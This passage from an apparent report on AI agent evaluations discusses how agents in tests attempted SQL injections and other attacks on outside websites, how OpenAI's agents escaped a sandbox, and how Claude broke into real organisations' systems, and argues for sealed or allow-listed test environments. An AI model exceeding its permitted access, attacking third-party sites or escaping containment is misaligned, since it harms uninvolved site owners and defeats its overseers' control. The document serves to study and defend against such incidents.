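
The October test differed from the three earlier tests in its purpose and its safeguards. In the earlier tests, the agents were told to hack, and their mistake was attacking the wrong target or using methods outside the exercise. The October task didn't call for any attack, and the API safeguards were on.

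The October experiment suggests that using the strictest precautions only for hacking exercises is not enough, because other tests could also end in attacks on outsiders. Agents search the web in tests of research, shopping and office work, and a hard question in any of them might lead an agent to a login page.

Not every such test is equally dangerous. Trajectory Labs combined an impossible task with an order never to stop, and a team that only wants to measure a model's mathematical ability would have little reason to do the same. The case for isolation is strongest when the testers are trying to provoke misbehaviour or when the agent may have no honest way to finish. But testers can't always tell in advance which tests most need isolation, because some of OpenAI's tasks were impossible by accident, and a mistake in AISI's prompt made a solvable task look unsolvable within the rules.

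The October attacks should also have been easier to catch because the task had an ordinary purpose. Irregular explains that monitoring a hacking exercise is hard because the logs are full of attacks the model is supposed to make, and existing tools flag most of them. An agent looking for mathematics answers has no legitimate reason to attempt an SQL injection, so a single attempt could have triggered an alarm. Trajectory Labs therefore had less excuse than Irregular for lacking extra safeguards.

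### Isolation against realism

Testers have good reasons to want internet access. Irregular argues that it is sometimes critical in a hacking test because real attackers use the internet, and a test without it may underestimate what they could do with the model. AISI allowed access for the same reason and to let agents download tools. An underestimate can also hurt outsiders, since a lab may then release a model it should have held back.

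This argument applies less to Trajectory Labs, which wanted to know what agents would try rather than what they could achieve. An agent that attempts an SQL injection on a sealed copy of a website has made the same choice as one that attempts it on the real site, provided it believes the copy is real.

The hard part is convincing the agent that the setting is real. Some of the October agents recognised the local copy, and a sealed environment gives an agent more clues that it is being tested, such as dead links and searches that return nothing. A model that suspects a test may behave better or worse than usual. Trajectory Labs therefore needed a convincing setting more than a hacking test does, though it needed the real internet less.

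Building a good imitation of the internet takes work. Testers could save a few thousand web pages, build a search engine for them, and have a colleague pose as a website's staff to answer the agents' messages. The testers would bear this burden themselves, whereas a test on the live internet shifts some of it to other people. In October, Epoch's staff had to investigate strange traffic, set up a hotline and write an incident report for an experiment they hadn't agreed to. It seems fairer for the burden to fall on the people who choose to run a test and benefit from the results.

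Testers can also choose something between a sealed environment and the open internet. AISI is building finer network controls into its cyber ranges and already uses them in its other evaluations. These let testers limit agents to a short list of approved addresses. This is safer than blocking particular sites, which Trajectory Labs tried when its agents kept returning to Epoch. But it doesn't protect the approved sites themselves. Epoch's site would have been on the list in the first run, so Trajectory Labs would still have needed Epoch's consent.

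Isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and researchers doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents. Isolating the agents would have been easier for Trajectory Labs than for OpenAI, because it had dozens of them instead of tens of thousands. Still, Argon is good at finding flaws in software, so "fully isolated" ought to mean no internet connection at all, rather than a connection that software is supposed to block.

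Anthropic has gone furthest in isolating its tests. Wright (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* that over the summer the company paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models after Claude had broken into three organisations' systems. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. It called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

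Anthropic's suspension is close to what Trajectory Labs now recommends, and it was announced before the late-October test on Epoch's site. Trajectory Labs could have taken the same precaution from the start. The suspension will be harder to maintain long term, because Anthropic's customers use Claude on the live internet. If some misbehaviour appears only there, sealed evaluations will miss it, and customers and website owners will find out first.
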